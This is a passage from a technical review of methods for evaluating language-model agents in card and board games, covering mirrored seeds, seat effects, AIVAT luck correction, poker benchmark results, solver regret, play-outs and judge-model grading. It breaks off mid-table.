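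### Seat effects and missing halves

Swapping seats also removes the bias from who moves first, which can exist even in games without luck. In Dark Hex, players place stones on a board of hexagonal cells and try to connect two opposite sides, but they discover an opponent's stone only by trying to place one on the same cell. The game has no cards or dice, so a matched seed controls nothing, yet Plomecka and colleagues report that the first mover won 61.6% of 2,424 games. The standard error is about one percentage point, so the difference from 50% is far too large to be chance.

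If one of two equal agents always moved first, it would win about 62% of games and look clearly stronger. Let *s* be an agent's average result over both seats and *h* the advantage of moving first. The agent averages *s* + *h* when it moves first and *s* − *h* when it moves second, so its average over equal numbers of games in each seat is *s*. This works even when *h* is unknown, which is useful because *h* probably differs between pairs of models. In Four in a Row, the first player can force a win on the standard board, so two perfect players would each win one game of every mirrored pair.

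Choosing seats at random would also remove the bias on average, but an agent could still move first more often than its opponent over a short series. Burch and colleagues treat the choice of seat as another chance event and correct for it along with the cards. Exact alternation is simpler when the evaluator controls the schedule, but it does not by itself ensure that an agent plays each deal from both seats. *LocusRL* alternates seats from game to game, so each version plays 30 games in each seat but plays any given deal from only one seat.

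A simple seat swap doesn't work in games with more than two players. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) tests 12 language-model agents on ten three-player strategy games. Each agent plays each game 12 times, balanced across the seats. To compare three ordinary programs (one that moves at random, one that follows simple rules and one that searches ahead), the evaluators ran each in 60 matches with the same setup seeds, seats and language-model opponents. This design controls the starting conditions well, although the opponents' replies can still vary.

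For two-player games where seats can matter, Game Arena's scheduler creates episodes in both seat orders with the same randomly generated seed. It runs about every four minutes and requests a limited number of new episodes each time, so one half of a mirrored pair can be included in a batch while the other is left out. To make this less likely, the scheduler gives both halves the same random sorting key, which keeps them next to each other in the queue.

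If one game of a mirrored pair is missing, the scheduler keeps it on the list of possible requests. Plomecka and colleagues call this mirror repair. It applies even when the estimate of which model is better is already certain enough that the scheduler would otherwise request no more games. A game in progress counts as allocated, so the scheduler doesn't request it twice. But repairs don't always take priority over new pairs, and a finished game enters the estimate of the models' strength even if its mirror is unfinished. The data can therefore include some games with no mirror at any moment.

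A few unpaired games do little harm if they are missing at random, but a systematic gap can bias the results. If an agent often times out as second player in Dark Hex and the evaluator drops those games, the remaining games will favour it. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' poker totals have a small gap, with 179,936 hands each for Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 and 180,000 for each of the other models. The 64 missing hands presumably come from a match between the two, and they are too few to affect the ranking.

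### Known seeds and remembered cards

GameLab's published list of seeds lets others check its results, but it also lets anyone with the same game program start it from seed 201 and see both hands and the order of the stock. An agent that can run code could do this during a game if it knew the seed and the shuffling method. Records of earlier games on those seeds could also end up in a model's training data. Publishing the seeds after the games and choosing new, unpredictable ones for the next round would keep the results checkable and remove most of this risk.

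Reusing seeds can mislead evaluators even when nobody cheats. A developer who tries 20 prompts on the same 25 deals and keeps the best will partly select the prompt that happens to suit those deals. Matching seeds doesn't solve this, because it cancels only the luck that two agents share. The 25 deals may favor an aggressive agent over a cautious one, and replaying them many times won't show how the two compare on other deals.

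*LocusRL* gives an example of accidental seed reuse. Training had used 200 consecutive seeds, and an early evaluation started ten places into the same range, so all 60 of its games repeated random streams from training. The experimenters kept that result separate and set a new schedule of seeds with no overlap before retesting the same trained models. They point out that new seeds don't guarantee new positions. In a game as small as Leduc hold'em, a model will meet familiar situations whatever the seed.

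A mirrored match can become invalid if models remember the first half while playing the second. Game Arena's poker prompts include all earlier hands of an episode, so if the mirrored hands were played in the same episode, a model could look up its opponent's cards and every shared card still to come. The match would then test whether models notice the repetition. Game Arena avoids this by playing the two halves as independent episodes, which works only if each episode starts with an empty history.

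OS Poker plays its mirrored hands one after the other, so it depends even more on what the agents can remember. At each decision, Softmax's server sends the model its instructions, its own cards and the public state of the table. The repetition is harmless if the model receives nothing else. But adding a memory of past hands, normally a sensible improvement for a poker agent, would expose the cards in every second hand.

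The same applies to any agent that keeps notes between episodes. An evaluator can clear the notes before the second half or run both halves from copies of the same saved memory. Swapping two suits throughout the deck, such as hearts and spades, gives some extra protection because it makes the deal harder to recognise without changing the strength of any poker hand.

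## Can luck be subtracted from a result?

Besides matching the deals, an evaluator who knows the odds of each draw can estimate how much a draw was worth and subtract that amount from the result.

Suppose a game has a single draw, which is equally likely to be good or bad. A good draw adds 4 points to the agent's score and a bad one subtracts 4. The agent's good play adds 1 point either way, so it scores +5 or −3. Its average score is 1, but the standard deviation is 4, so even after 100 games the standard error of the average is 0.4.

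Let *u* be the evaluator's estimate of what each draw is worth, here +4 for the good one and −4 for the bad one. The expected value of *u* before the draw, E[*u*], is zero. After each game the evaluator adds the correction

E[*u*] − *u*(observed),

which is −4 after a good draw and +4 after a bad one. The corrected score is 5 − 4 = 1 or −3 + 4 = 1, so a single game reveals the agent's true edge.

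### Why a poor estimate is still safe

In real games nobody knows exactly what a draw is worth. The estimate *u* comes from a value function, a rule that assigns an expected result to each position, and the rule may be crude. Here is what the same game gives with worse estimates:

| *u* for good and bad draws | Score after a good draw | Score after a bad draw | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
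| No correction | 5 | −3 | 1 | 4 |
| +4 and −4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| +1 and −3 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| −4 and +4 | 9 | −7 | 1 | 8 |

The average stays at 1 even in the last row, where the evaluator has the draws the wrong way round. To see why, write *p*(*o*) for the probability of draw *o*. The average correction is

Σ *p*(*o*) (E[*u*] − *u*(*o*)) = E[*u*] − Σ *p*(*o*) *u*(*o*) = E[*u*] − E[*u*] = 0.

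This holds for any *u*, provided the probabilities are right and the evaluator chose *u* without looking at the draws. In a game with many draws, the evaluator adds one correction for each, using the probabilities given everything that happened before that draw. Each correction averages zero whatever came before it, so their sum does too. A bad value function can make the score noisier, but it can't bias the score toward either player.

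Statisticians call such a correction a control variate. If *w* is the luck estimate and ω is its known average, the evaluator can also scale the correction by a constant *c* and report R − *c*(*w* − ω) for a raw result R. The best choice of *c* reduces the variance to (1 − ρ²) Var R, where ρ is the correlation between R and *w*. A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces the number of games needed for the same precision by only a quarter. Reducing it tenfold requires a correlation of about 0.95.

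### From DIVAT to AIVAT

Poker researchers developed this idea in steps. DIVAT, from 2006, corrects for the cards using a value function from self-play, in which a fixed strategy plays every side. MIVAT, published by Martha White and Michael Bowling in 2009, accepts any value function, so an evaluator can fit one to records of past hands. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) reports that White and Bowling cut the standard deviation by up to about 62% in two-player poker with fixed bet sizes, but by only 23% in the no-limit game. Those cuts reduce the number of hands needed for the same precision by a factor of about seven in the first game and less than two in the second.

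MIVAT does not correct for luck in the players' own random choices. Another method, imaginary observations, corrects for part of this luck by using one player's known strategy. Burch and colleagues illustrate both methods, and their own AIVAT, with a hand of Leduc hold'em, whose deck has two jacks, two queens and two kings. Suppose the evaluator's program is the player with the known strategy and the agent is its opponent. The program holds Q♠ and the agent K♠. Both check, and the dealer turns up J♥. The program checks again, the agent bets 4 chips, and the program calls and loses 5 chips, including its ante.

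The agent couldn't see the program's card, so it would have been just as likely to make the same moves if the program had held J♠, Q♥ or K♥. The evaluator can therefore average over all four possibilities, weighting each by how likely the program was to play this way with it. With made-up probabilities for the program:

| Program's card | Chance of checking twice | Chance of then calling | Weight | Result of calling |
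|---|---|---|---|---|
| J♠ | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | +5 (pair of jacks) |
| Q♠ | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −5 |
| Q♥ | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −5 |
| K♥ | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 (tie) |

The weighted average is (1 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 0)/1.6 = −1.25. The evaluator records a loss of 1.25 chips for the program instead of 5, because most of the 5-chip loss came from the program happening to hold a queen.

Imaginary observations can also include an ending that the program could have chosen, such as a fold. They can't correct for the cards that everyone sees, or for choices after which the hand continues. AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool) corrects for both. It applies the same correction to card draws and to the program's moves, which is possible because the evaluator knows the probabilities of each.

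In the example, the program calls with a total weight of 1.6 and folds with a weight of 0.6, which costs it the 1-chip ante. Before it chose, its average result was

(1.6 × −1.25 + 0.6 × −1)/2.2 = −1.18.

The correction for calling is −1.18 − (−1.25) = +0.07, which gives a corrected result of −1.18. If the program had folded, the correction would have been −0.18 and the corrected result would still have been −1.18. With a queen, the program in effect chose at random between losing 1 chip and losing 5, and that choice no longer affects the agent's score. AIVAT then works back through the hand in the same way, correcting for the jack on the table, the program's earlier checks and the deal.

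### The formula, and whose strategy it needs

Let *z* be the hand as played and *v* the result. Let W be the set of endings that differ from *z* only in the program's hidden cards, and H a set of positions that differ only in the same way. Write π(*h*) for the probability that the dealer and the program do their part in reaching position *h*, leaving out the agent's choices. Then

AIVAT(*z*) = Σ π(*z*′) *v*(*z*′) / Σ π(*z*′) + Σ *k*(H),

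where the first two sums run over the endings *z*′ in W, and the last runs over every point in the hand at which the dealer or the program acted. The correction at such a point is

*k*(H) = [Σₐ Σₕ π(*ha*) *u*(*ha*)] / Σₕ π(*h*) − [Σₕ π(*ha\**) *u*(*ha\**)] / Σₕ π(*ha\**).

Here *ha* is the position after action *a*, and *a\** is the action or draw that occurred. AIVAT averages the result over the program's possible hands. Then, for each draw and each move by the program, it adds the average value before the event and subtracts the average value after it.

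The formula does not include the language model's strategy. The full probability of reaching *h* is π(*h*) multiplied by the probability that the model makes its own moves along the way. The model sees the same thing in every position in H, so this second factor is the same for all of them and cancels from the top and bottom of each fraction.

The average of *k*(H) is still zero for any *u*. The probability of *a\** at this point is Σₕ π(*ha\**) / Σₕ π(*h*). Multiplying the second fraction by that probability and summing over all actions gives the first fraction.

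AIVAT needs only the language model's actual moves and an opponent program that can report how it would have played every hand it might have held. This makes it practical, because estimating the model's strategy would take many repeated prompts at every decision. However, luck in the model's own sampling stays in the score. If the model might either call or fold and happens to sample the worse option, the full loss counts in its score.

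### How much AIVAT saves

Burch and colleagues tested the methods on 100,000 games of Leduc and a million hands of no-limit hold'em per match. The table gives standard deviations per hand, in chips, with only one player's strategy known for AIVAT:

| Match | Raw chips | MIVAT | MIVAT with imaginary observations | AIVAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, a near-perfect program against itself | 3.513 | 2.327 | 1.928 | 0.006 |
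| Leduc, the same program against one that calls or raises at random | 5.761 | 4.412 | 4.295 | 1.437 |
| No-limit hold'em, a weak program against itself | 25.962 | 21.293 | 16.073 | 8.095 |
| No-limit hold'em, the weak program against a strong one | 26.308 | 21.546 | 16.051 | 8.301 |

The number of hands an evaluator needs shrinks with the square of these figures. In the first row, AIVAT removes nearly all the noise because Leduc is small enough to solve and the value function comes from the same strategy that both sides play. That result shows that the method works, but not how much noise it would remove without those two advantages.

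The second row is closer to a test of language models, because the value function assumes sensible play and the opponent plays randomly. The saving is still sixteenfold. When Burch and colleagues also used knowledge of the random player's strategy to correct for its moves, the standard deviation rose from 1.437 to 1.782, because each extra correction used values that were wrong for this opponent and added noise. The estimates were still accurate. The true average in this match is 0.694 chips a game, and AIVAT gave 0.691 with a standard error of 0.005.

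In no-limit hold'em, subtracting luck cuts the number of hands needed about tenfold, even though the value function came from a drastically simplified version of the game that did not distinguish between most hands. Confirming a professional's edge of 5 bb/100 took about 260,000 raw hands in the earlier calculation, but takes about 25,000 once the standard deviation is reduced to 8.095 chips.

Better value functions further reduce the number of games needed. In a 2018 version of their paper, Burch and colleagues report an 85% lower standard deviation in a match between a program and humans, which gives the same precision as playing 44 times as many games. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) reports that DeepStack beat professionals by a corrected 48.6 big blinds per 100 hands (95% confidence interval ±4) over about 45,000 hands. Eleven of the professionals played 3,000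 hands each, and DeepStack's lead was statistically significant against ten of them. In the earlier Claudico match, 20,000 hands per player were not enough to rank the humans reliably.

### What the GTO Wizard Benchmark measured

Provost and colleagues built AIVAT into their GTO Wizard Benchmark, published in March 2026. The models played 5,000-hand matches against GTO Wizard's own program, which approximates an equilibrium strategy (one from which no player gains by deviating alone). They received the state of the hand as text, had no odds calculator, and returned an action with a sentence or two of reasoning. Running all fourteen models in the published price list cost $5,208 in total.

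The benchmark also shows where the luck came from. For GPT-5.4, averaging over every hand the program might have held reduces the raw win of 29.1 bb/100 to 5.5. The model's cards and the shared cards were worth another 9.6 bb/100 more than average, and the program's random choices had favoured it by 13.8. Subtracting both gives

5.5 − 9.6 − 13.8 = −17.8 bb/100 (with rounding).

These are some of the corrected scores:

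| Agent | Score (bb/100) | Figure after ± in the main results | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 8.6 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 | 15.1 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | −60.9 | 15 | 7.6 |
| Program that always folds | −64.6 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
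| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 25.6 | 13.1 |
| Program that always bets everything | −380.6 | 4.3 | 2.2 |

The figure after the ± needs care. Provost and colleagues describe it as the "standard deviation of the match", but comparison with their detailed results shows that it means two different things. For the GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 models it is one standard error. For all the other agents it is 1.96 standard errors, half the width of a 95% interval. A reader who took the column at face value would think that GPT-5.3's score was almost three times as precise as that of Claude Opus 4.6, when the real ratio is about 1.4. (GPT-4o also has two scores, −64.9 in the main results and −60.9 in the detailed ones.)

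GPT-5.3's lead over GPT-5.4 is 1.8 bb/100. The standard error of the gap is √(3.04² + 3.71²) = 4.8, so *z* is less than 0.4, and the 95% range for GPT-5.3's advantage runs from about −8 to +11. The data don't show which model is better. If 1.8 were the true gap, each model would need about 136,000 hands for an expected *z* of 1.96, at a combined cost of around $81,000. The two Claude models are also statistically indistinguishable from the leader. Gemini 3.1 Pro is clearly behind GPT-5.3, with a *z* of 3.9.

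GPT-4o and Grok 4 did about as well as a program that folds every hand, which loses at most 75 bb/100, the average of the two forced bets. GPT-4 lost almost twice that much. The smallest loss, 16 bb/100, is about three times a strong professional's usual winning margin, but it is close to the 19.4 bb/100 that Slumbot lost to the same company's program in 2022. That comparison is rough because the program may have changed since then. The scores measure only losses to this one opponent, which doesn't adapt to exploit a player's habits.

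*PokerSkill* reports newer results from April and May 2026. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 bb/100 and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 17.0. A harness with expert poker advice reduced GPT-5.5's loss to 5.7. The plain-prompt margins are 2.5 and 2.8, but their meaning is again unclear because the results caption says they are one standard error, while an appendix says all intervals are at the 95% level. On either reading, GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.3's earlier score is too small to be significant.

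### Tenfold or thirtyfold?

Provost and colleagues say that AIVAT reduces the number of hands needed by a factor of ten, which matches the original hold'em experiment. *PokerSkill* claims a thirtyfold reduction for the same benchmark but gives no data to support it. If that figure is right, 5,000 corrected hands are equivalent to 150,000 raw ones.

The published scores allow a rough check. A model's raw result minus its corrected score is the luck that AIVAT removed. For the nine strongest language models, this was typically about 23 bb/100, and the remaining noise was about 4.3 bb/100. If the two parts are unrelated, the raw variance was 23² + 4.3², or about 29 times the corrected variance. For the six weakest models, the same calculation gives a factor of only 8. Both figures are uncertain, and the first, based on nine models, could be anywhere from about 15 to 90. Still, they suggest that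 both claims may be reasonable, for different players. The value function describes strong play, so its estimates fit the better models more closely.

The program that always folds is an extreme case because it can never win or lose more than one big blind in a hand. Given its average loss, the standard error of its raw result after 5,000 hands can't exceed 1.1 bb/100, but the standard error of its corrected score is 1.7 bb/100. If the program played as many hands as the models did, AIVAT made its score noisier.

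Outsiders can also use the same figures to test for bias, which is useful because GTO Wizard's program is proprietary and they can't recompute the corrections. The luck removed should average zero over many models. Over the fifteen in the detailed results, it averages −2.5 bb/100 with a standard error of about 6.5.

### Value functions chosen after the match

The proof that corrections average zero assumes that the evaluator fixed *u* before seeing the draws. Kim and Sandholm show how misleading the corrected results can be if the evaluator chooses *u* afterwards. Suppose that in the toy game the agent gets two good draws in a row and scores +5 each time. An evaluator who then sets *u* at 20 for a good draw and 0 for a bad one subtracts 10 from each result and reports an average of −5. Setting *u* at −20 for a good draw gives an average of +15. The evaluator can get any average this way because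 the good and bad draws in the sample don't balance.

Poker offers far more room for this because almost every hand in the sample follows a unique path. Kim and Sandholm used 10,000 hands of six-player no-limit hold'em in which the program Pluribus played against professionals. They gave *u* a separate adjustable value for every position that the calculation needed, then tuned those values by computer to minimize the sample variance. In the resulting estimates, all fourteen players, including Pluribus, won more than 200 bb/100, with standard errors between about 2.5 and 11, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses.

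Kim and Sandholm next tuned *u* for statistical significance. For each player, they found one value function that "proved" the player had won and another that "proved" the player had lost on the same hands. Each result was at least 19 standard errors from zero. They know of no published match in which this happened, and they stress that the original Pluribus analysis was correct. They advise fixing the value function before seeing the evaluation data. A weaker safeguard, which they used in their own later experiments, is to fit *u* on some hands and apply it only to the others.

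Anyone who builds a luck correction for a new game faces this risk. A small sample standard error looks like evidence of a good value function, and an evaluator who tries several functions and keeps the one with the smallest error creates a milder version of the same problem. The safe order is to choose the value function *u* using old games, publish it, and then run the match.

Kim and Sandholm also propose giving less weight to hands where the value function's estimates are less certain. This reduced their standard error from 9.9 to 7.5 bb/100, which means 43% fewer hands would give the same precision. But the standard error of the raw chip results was 8.8, so part of the improvement only made up for a poor value function, and the saving over using no correction was about 27%. Weighting can also bring back bias. If an agent loses most of its money in unusual, large pots, where estimates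 are least certain, those losses will count for less. The estimated bias was 0.3 bb/100 with their main value function, but 8 bb/100 with two alternatives, which is larger than the standard error.

### Games without a strong program

The Pluribus hands also show how much knowing one player's strategy helps in removing luck from a result. In raw chips, Pluribus lost 7.0 bb/100 with a standard error of 8.8. Its developers had its probabilities for every decision, so they could use AIVAT, which estimated a win of 4.8 bb/100 with a standard error of 2.5. That reduces the number of hands needed for the same precision about twelvefold. Kim and Sandholm didn't have those probabilities and could correct only for the cards. When they fitted the value function by White and Bowling's method, the standard error was 8.5, hardly better than with raw chips. Kim and Sandholm attribute part of this to overfitting,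 in which the function learned accidents of the hands it was fitted to.

An evaluator who pits language models against each other, as Game Arena does, is in Kim and Sandholm's position. To correct for the randomness in an opponent's moves, the evaluator could send it the same prompt again, perhaps ten times, and compare the value of its actual move with the average value of the new answers. If the repeats are independent, the correction averages zero. But ten repeats would multiply the cost of that player's calls by eleven, and the money might be better spent on more matches.

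The evaluator may also lack a value function, since most card games have no program that can reliably evaluate a position, but a simple rule may still help. In gin rummy, *u* could be a multiple of the difference between the two players' unmatched points after the deal. The evaluator can find its average by dealing thousands of random hands on a computer, without calling the model. If, for illustration, that difference had a correlation of 0.4 with the result, the correction would save 16% of the matches. This gain is modest but takes very little work, and the evaluator can estimate it in advance from old games.

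In a deck-building game like Slay the Spire 2, *u* would have to predict how a card picked up in the first fight affects a run with hundreds of decisions left. The same card may be excellent in one deck and useless in another, so values fitted to one agent's runs may be nearly unrelated to another agent's luck. In Werewolf, the main chance event is the assignment of roles, and an evaluator can correct for that or just rotate the roles. Most of the remaining randomness comes from what the models say to each other, and no one knows the probabilities involved.

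## Can decisions be scored without waiting for the outcome?

AIVAT removes much of the luck from a finished hand, but it still gives one number for all the decisions in it. To find out which decisions were good, an evaluator has to estimate what each one was worth when the agent made it. In principle, the value of taking action *a* at information set I is

Q(I, *a*) = Σₕ P(*h* | I) · E[*u* | *h*, *a*],

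where *h* runs over the game states in I, P(*h* | I) is the probability of each, and E[*u* | *h*, *a*] is the average final result after taking *a* in that state. The formula requires two things that evaluators usually don't know: how likely each hidden state is, which depends on how the opponent plays, and how everyone will play for the rest of the game. Evaluators get round this by measuring progress, consulting a solver, playing out the rest of the game many times, or asking another model for its opinion.

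### Progress marks

A progress mark is a number that the game program can report at any time, such as the floor an agent has reached or the points it has. It is easy to collect and can show differences between agents that never win. For instance, *AlphaDefect* (2026) describes a project that used human demonstrations to improve an agent's harness for Slay the Spire 2. The average floor reached rose from 18.17 to 28.83.

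More progress doesn't always mean more wins. Cheng and colleagues ran several versions of an agent ten times each on the same game, scoring defeats by floors reached and major opponents beaten. The version with a bare prompt won three times and averaged 70.4 points out of 100, while one with a fuller prompt won four times but averaged 69.6 because its defeats came earlier. Winning runs end on floor 48, so an agent that always died there would average about 83, slightly more than the version with memory and skills, which averaged 82.1 and won six of its ten runs. When they gave the same memory and skills to Qwen 3.6 27B, its average score rose by 84.5%, from 14.6 to 26.9. It won none of its five runs with or without them, and the 95% interval for the higher score extends down to 13.8.

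A mark can also penalise an agent that invests early for a later gain. Müller and Müller (2026), in *Cattle Trade*, test models on a game of auctions and bluffing in which players collect sets of four animal cards. The score is

(total value of completed sets) × (number of completed sets).

A set of four horses is worth 1,000 points, a set of four cows 800 and a set of four chickens 10. A player with three horses and three cows has no points and trails a player with four chickens. One more horse and one more cow would raise the first player's score to (1,000 + 800) × 2 = 3,600. An evaluator who scored each purchase by the points it added would credit only the card that completed each set.

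Measures of playing style also have problems. Müller and Müller calculate how narrowly players outbid their opponents in trades with hidden offers. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 nano wasted the least money by this measure, yet both finished in the weakest group. Final points per coin spent agrees better with the ranking, but some of that agreement is automatic because the measure includes the final score.

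The ideal progress mark would be the expected final result from the current position, which an evaluator could try to estimate from old games. Any error in that estimate would bias the score, because the progress mark replaces the actual result, whereas a poor estimate in AIVAT only adds noise.

### Regret against a solver's move

In small games, a program called a solver can calculate Q. The usual method is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), in which the solver plays against itself many times and keeps a running total for every action. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, give the update after round *t* as

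R*ₜ*(*a*) = R*ₜ*₋₁(*a*) + *u*(*a*) − *u*(σ*ₜ*),

where *u*(*a*) is the expected result of choosing *a* and *u*(σ*ₜ*) that of the solver's current mixture of actions. The solver then plays the actions with high totals more often. In two-player zero-sum games, its average strategy approaches an equilibrium.

An evaluator can then score an agent's move by its regret, the value it gave up compared with the best move:

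regret(I, *a*) = max*_b* Q(I, *b*) − Q(I, *a*).

The solver's strategy supplies both the probabilities of the hidden states and the play assumed after the decision, so later luck does not affect the score.

Scoring moves against a solver's strategy can mislead when the opponent plays differently from the solver. In the earlier poker example, the opponent bets 5 big blinds into a pot of 10 and the agent's hand beats only a bluff. An equilibrium opponent bluffs here one time in four, so calling is worth (1/4)(15) − (3/4)(5) = 0, the same as folding, and both moves have zero regret. But folding gives up 1.67 big blinds on average against an opponent who bluffs one time in three, and calling loses 5 against one who never bluffs. An agent that notices either habit and adjusts to it scores no better than one that doesn't.

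Zero regret on every move also doesn't guarantee a sound strategy. An agent that always folds in this spot has zero regret, but an opponent who noticed could bluff with every weak hand and take the pot each time. The agent has to call two times in three to make those bluffs unprofitable. An evaluator can detect this flaw only by measuring how often the agent calls, across many similar hands or by sending the same prompt repeatedly.

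### Play-outs from a saved state

Most games are too large to solve, but an evaluator who can save and restore the game can estimate Q by experiment:

1. Save the game at the decision.
2. Make one of the possible moves and play on to the end, with a fixed player in every seat.
3. Restore the game and repeat, *m* times in all, then average the results.
4. Do the same for every other move under comparison.

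Search programs use such play-outs to choose moves. *Task-Aware LLM Council with Adaptive Decision Pathways for Decision Support* (2026) notes that the conventional method needs a game the program can simulate and reset.

Suppose an agent in a deck-building game takes a card that helps in the next few fights over one that becomes strong only later. The evaluator plays 200 runs to the end after each choice, with these made-up results:

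| Card | Wins | Estimated chance of winning | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps early | 58 of 200 | 29% | 3.2 points |
| Helps later | 74 of 200 | 37% | 3.4 points |

The agent's choice appears to be worse by 8 percentage points. The standard error of the gap is √(3.2² + 3.4²) = 4.7 points, so *z* is 1.7 and the 95% range is −1 to 17 points. If the percentages stayed the same over 400 runs per card, *z* would be 2.4. A progress mark taken after the next few fights might well have been higher for the other card.

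The comparison is unfair to the agent when the evaluator uses the same play-outs to find the best move and to measure its value. Suppose three cards are equally good and each has about a one-in-three chance of winning. After 200 play-outs of each, the card with the most wins will look about 2.8 percentage points better than it is, on average. An agent that picked any of the three would appear to lose about that much on average, although it made no mistake. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the best card from one set of play-outs and using a new set to measure the gap between that card and the agent's.

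Hidden cards cause a subtler error. In the poker example, the saved state includes the opponent's hand, so calling wins 15 big blinds in every play-out if the opponent is bluffing and loses 5 in every one otherwise. Even a thousand play-outs would only measure the value of calling against that hand, which the agent couldn't see. The evaluator has to deal the hidden cards again for each play-out, weighting each possible hand by how likely it is given the opponent's bet. If half the possible hands are weak, giving each hand equal weight makes calling worth (1/2)(15) − (1/2)(5) = 5 big blinds. But if the opponent always bets strong hands and bets weak ones half the time, only one bet in three is a bluff, and the correct value is about 1.67 big blinds.

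The estimate also depends on who plays the rest of the game. Ordinary programs are fast. According to *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026), the search program Spire Mentor runs 8,000 simulations for each combat decision in about 112 milliseconds, but it won only 14% of its reported runs at the highest difficulty. If a program like this played the rest of the game, a card that takes skill to use might seem less valuable than it would be to a better player.

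Having the language model itself play out the rest of the run would answer the question more directly, but assessing a single card choice would take about 13,000 calls. This assumes 400 play-outs from the halfway point and a median of 67 strategic calls per full run.

Model play-outs also need a control. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) describes 30 social deduction games with a save point at the start of each day. The experimenters replay a day with one speaker's wording changed and see how the other agents' decisions differ. Because their model's answers vary even at temperature 0, they also run two unchanged replays for each speaker. They reuse stored answers up to the first changed speech so that earlier random differences don't affect the comparison. An evaluator testing alternative moves could take the same precautions.

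### Ratings by a judge model

A judge is a second language model that reads a record of the decision and grades it. This needs neither a solver nor a saved state. Dai and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to judge 20 explanations from each of several poker-playing models. The judge sees the position, the model's written reasoning and its final action, and gives 0, 1 or 2 for each of these qualities:

- whether the reasoning relies on principles such as pot odds or on hunches;
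- whether its facts are correct, for which the judge also receives calculated winning chances;
- whether the reasoning leads to the action the model took.

Dai and colleagues report a "knowing–doing gap" between the models' reasoning and their play. In Leduc hold'em, however, the models mostly did what their reasoning implied, with average grades for the match between the two ranging from 1.53 out of 2 for Qwen2.5-3B to 1.87 for GPT-4.1-mini. Factual errors were a much bigger problem for Qwen2.5-3B, which averaged 0.18 for accuracy. The averages also don't show how serious each mismatch was. Over 20 explanations, o4-mini's average of 1.85 gives a total three points below the maximum, which could mean three ambiguous explanations or one contradiction and one ambiguous explanation.

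In one published example, the model's action clearly contradicts its reasoning: GPT-4o holds the king of spades and the ten of clubs, writes that the best decision is to call, and then folds. The other example doesn't match the paper's description, that Qwen2.5-3B recognised a weak hand as a fold but raised. In the printed reasoning, the model calls the hand decent and recommends a raise. It wrongly describes a two and a ten of different suits as a "suited connector" (two neighbouring cards of the same suit), but its action follows its reasoning.

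There is limited evidence that the judge is reliable. Dai and colleagues used GPT-5 to prepare 20 professional-style explanations, and the judge gave them all full marks, but a judge that gave everything full marks would also have passed this test. They adjusted the grading instructions using a few good, medium and poor examples, but they report no test on new poor ones. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, was also one of the models being compared, so it graded its own reasoning.

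A judge may reward text that only sounds expert. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 5,000 professional-style explanations, filtered with the same three grades, and then on the results of games against itself. The model's grade for principled reasoning in Leduc hold'em rose from 0.95 to 1.89, while its factual accuracy barely changed. Its average loss per 100 games against the same seven opponents rose from 48 to about 80 chips. That increase may be noise, but there is no sign that the model's play improved along with its reasoning grade.

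### Stated beliefs and actions in five small games

In a solvable game, an evaluator can compare a model's statements with its actions without a judge. *Instrumenting Failure* (Michael Kingston, Sonit Singh and Alan Blair, November 2026) scored every decision made by three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters. The models played Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em, Goofspiel (a game of secret bids), Liar's Dice and a four-cell version of Dark Hex.

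The three models faced an opponent that always bets, a program trained by self-play, a solver's equilibrium strategy, and a program designed to play the best response to a solver-like opponent. In Goofspiel and Dark Hex, this last program used a fixed fallback strategy. Without memory between hands, the models made about 1.19 million decisions in total.

Kingston and colleagues defined eight measures:

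| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Invariance | Does play stay the same when the actions get new names? |
| Adaptivity | Do results against an opponent improve over many hands? |
| Randomisation | How much value does the agent lose against the solver's best move, compared with random play? |
| Payoff sensitivity | Does play stay the same when all payoffs change scale? |
| Calibration | Are the stated probabilities closer to the truth than equal probabilities would be? |
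| Sequential rationality | How far is play from the solver's in positions that the solver almost never reaches? |
| Belief | Are the stated beliefs accurate, and do the actions fit them? |
| Value of information | In Dark Hex, how much of the available benefit from gaining information does the agent capture? |

For the belief measure, the harness first asks the model for its move. A separate call then asks for the probability of each possible hidden state, such as the rank of the opponent's card. Kingston and colleagues compare this answer with the equilibrium posterior, the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives if the opponent plays the solver's strategy. The gap between the two is the total variation distance,

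TVD(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ |*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)|.

If a model gives the opponent a 50% chance of a jack, 30% of a queen and 20% of a king, and the correct figures are 20%, 40% and 40%, the distance is ½(0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.3. This is how much probability the model would have to move between cards to match the correct figures. The distance is 0 when the two sets of figures are identical and 1 when no card has a positive probability in both.

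Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common alternative to total variation distance, can become infinite if one distribution gives zero probability to something that has positive probability in the other. The models sometimes gave probability to ranks that the opponent couldn't hold. Total variation distance avoids this problem, but it doesn't show whether an error matters, because a belief can be 0.3 away from the truth and still lead to the right move.

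For the actions, Kingston and colleagues calculate which moves would be best if the stated belief were true and the solver's strategy played the rest of the game. They then measure how much probability the model puts on those moves. These are the averages without memory, at temperature 0:

| | Qwen2.5-14B | OLMo-2-13B | Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of stated belief from posterior | 0.250 | 0.283 | 0.288 |
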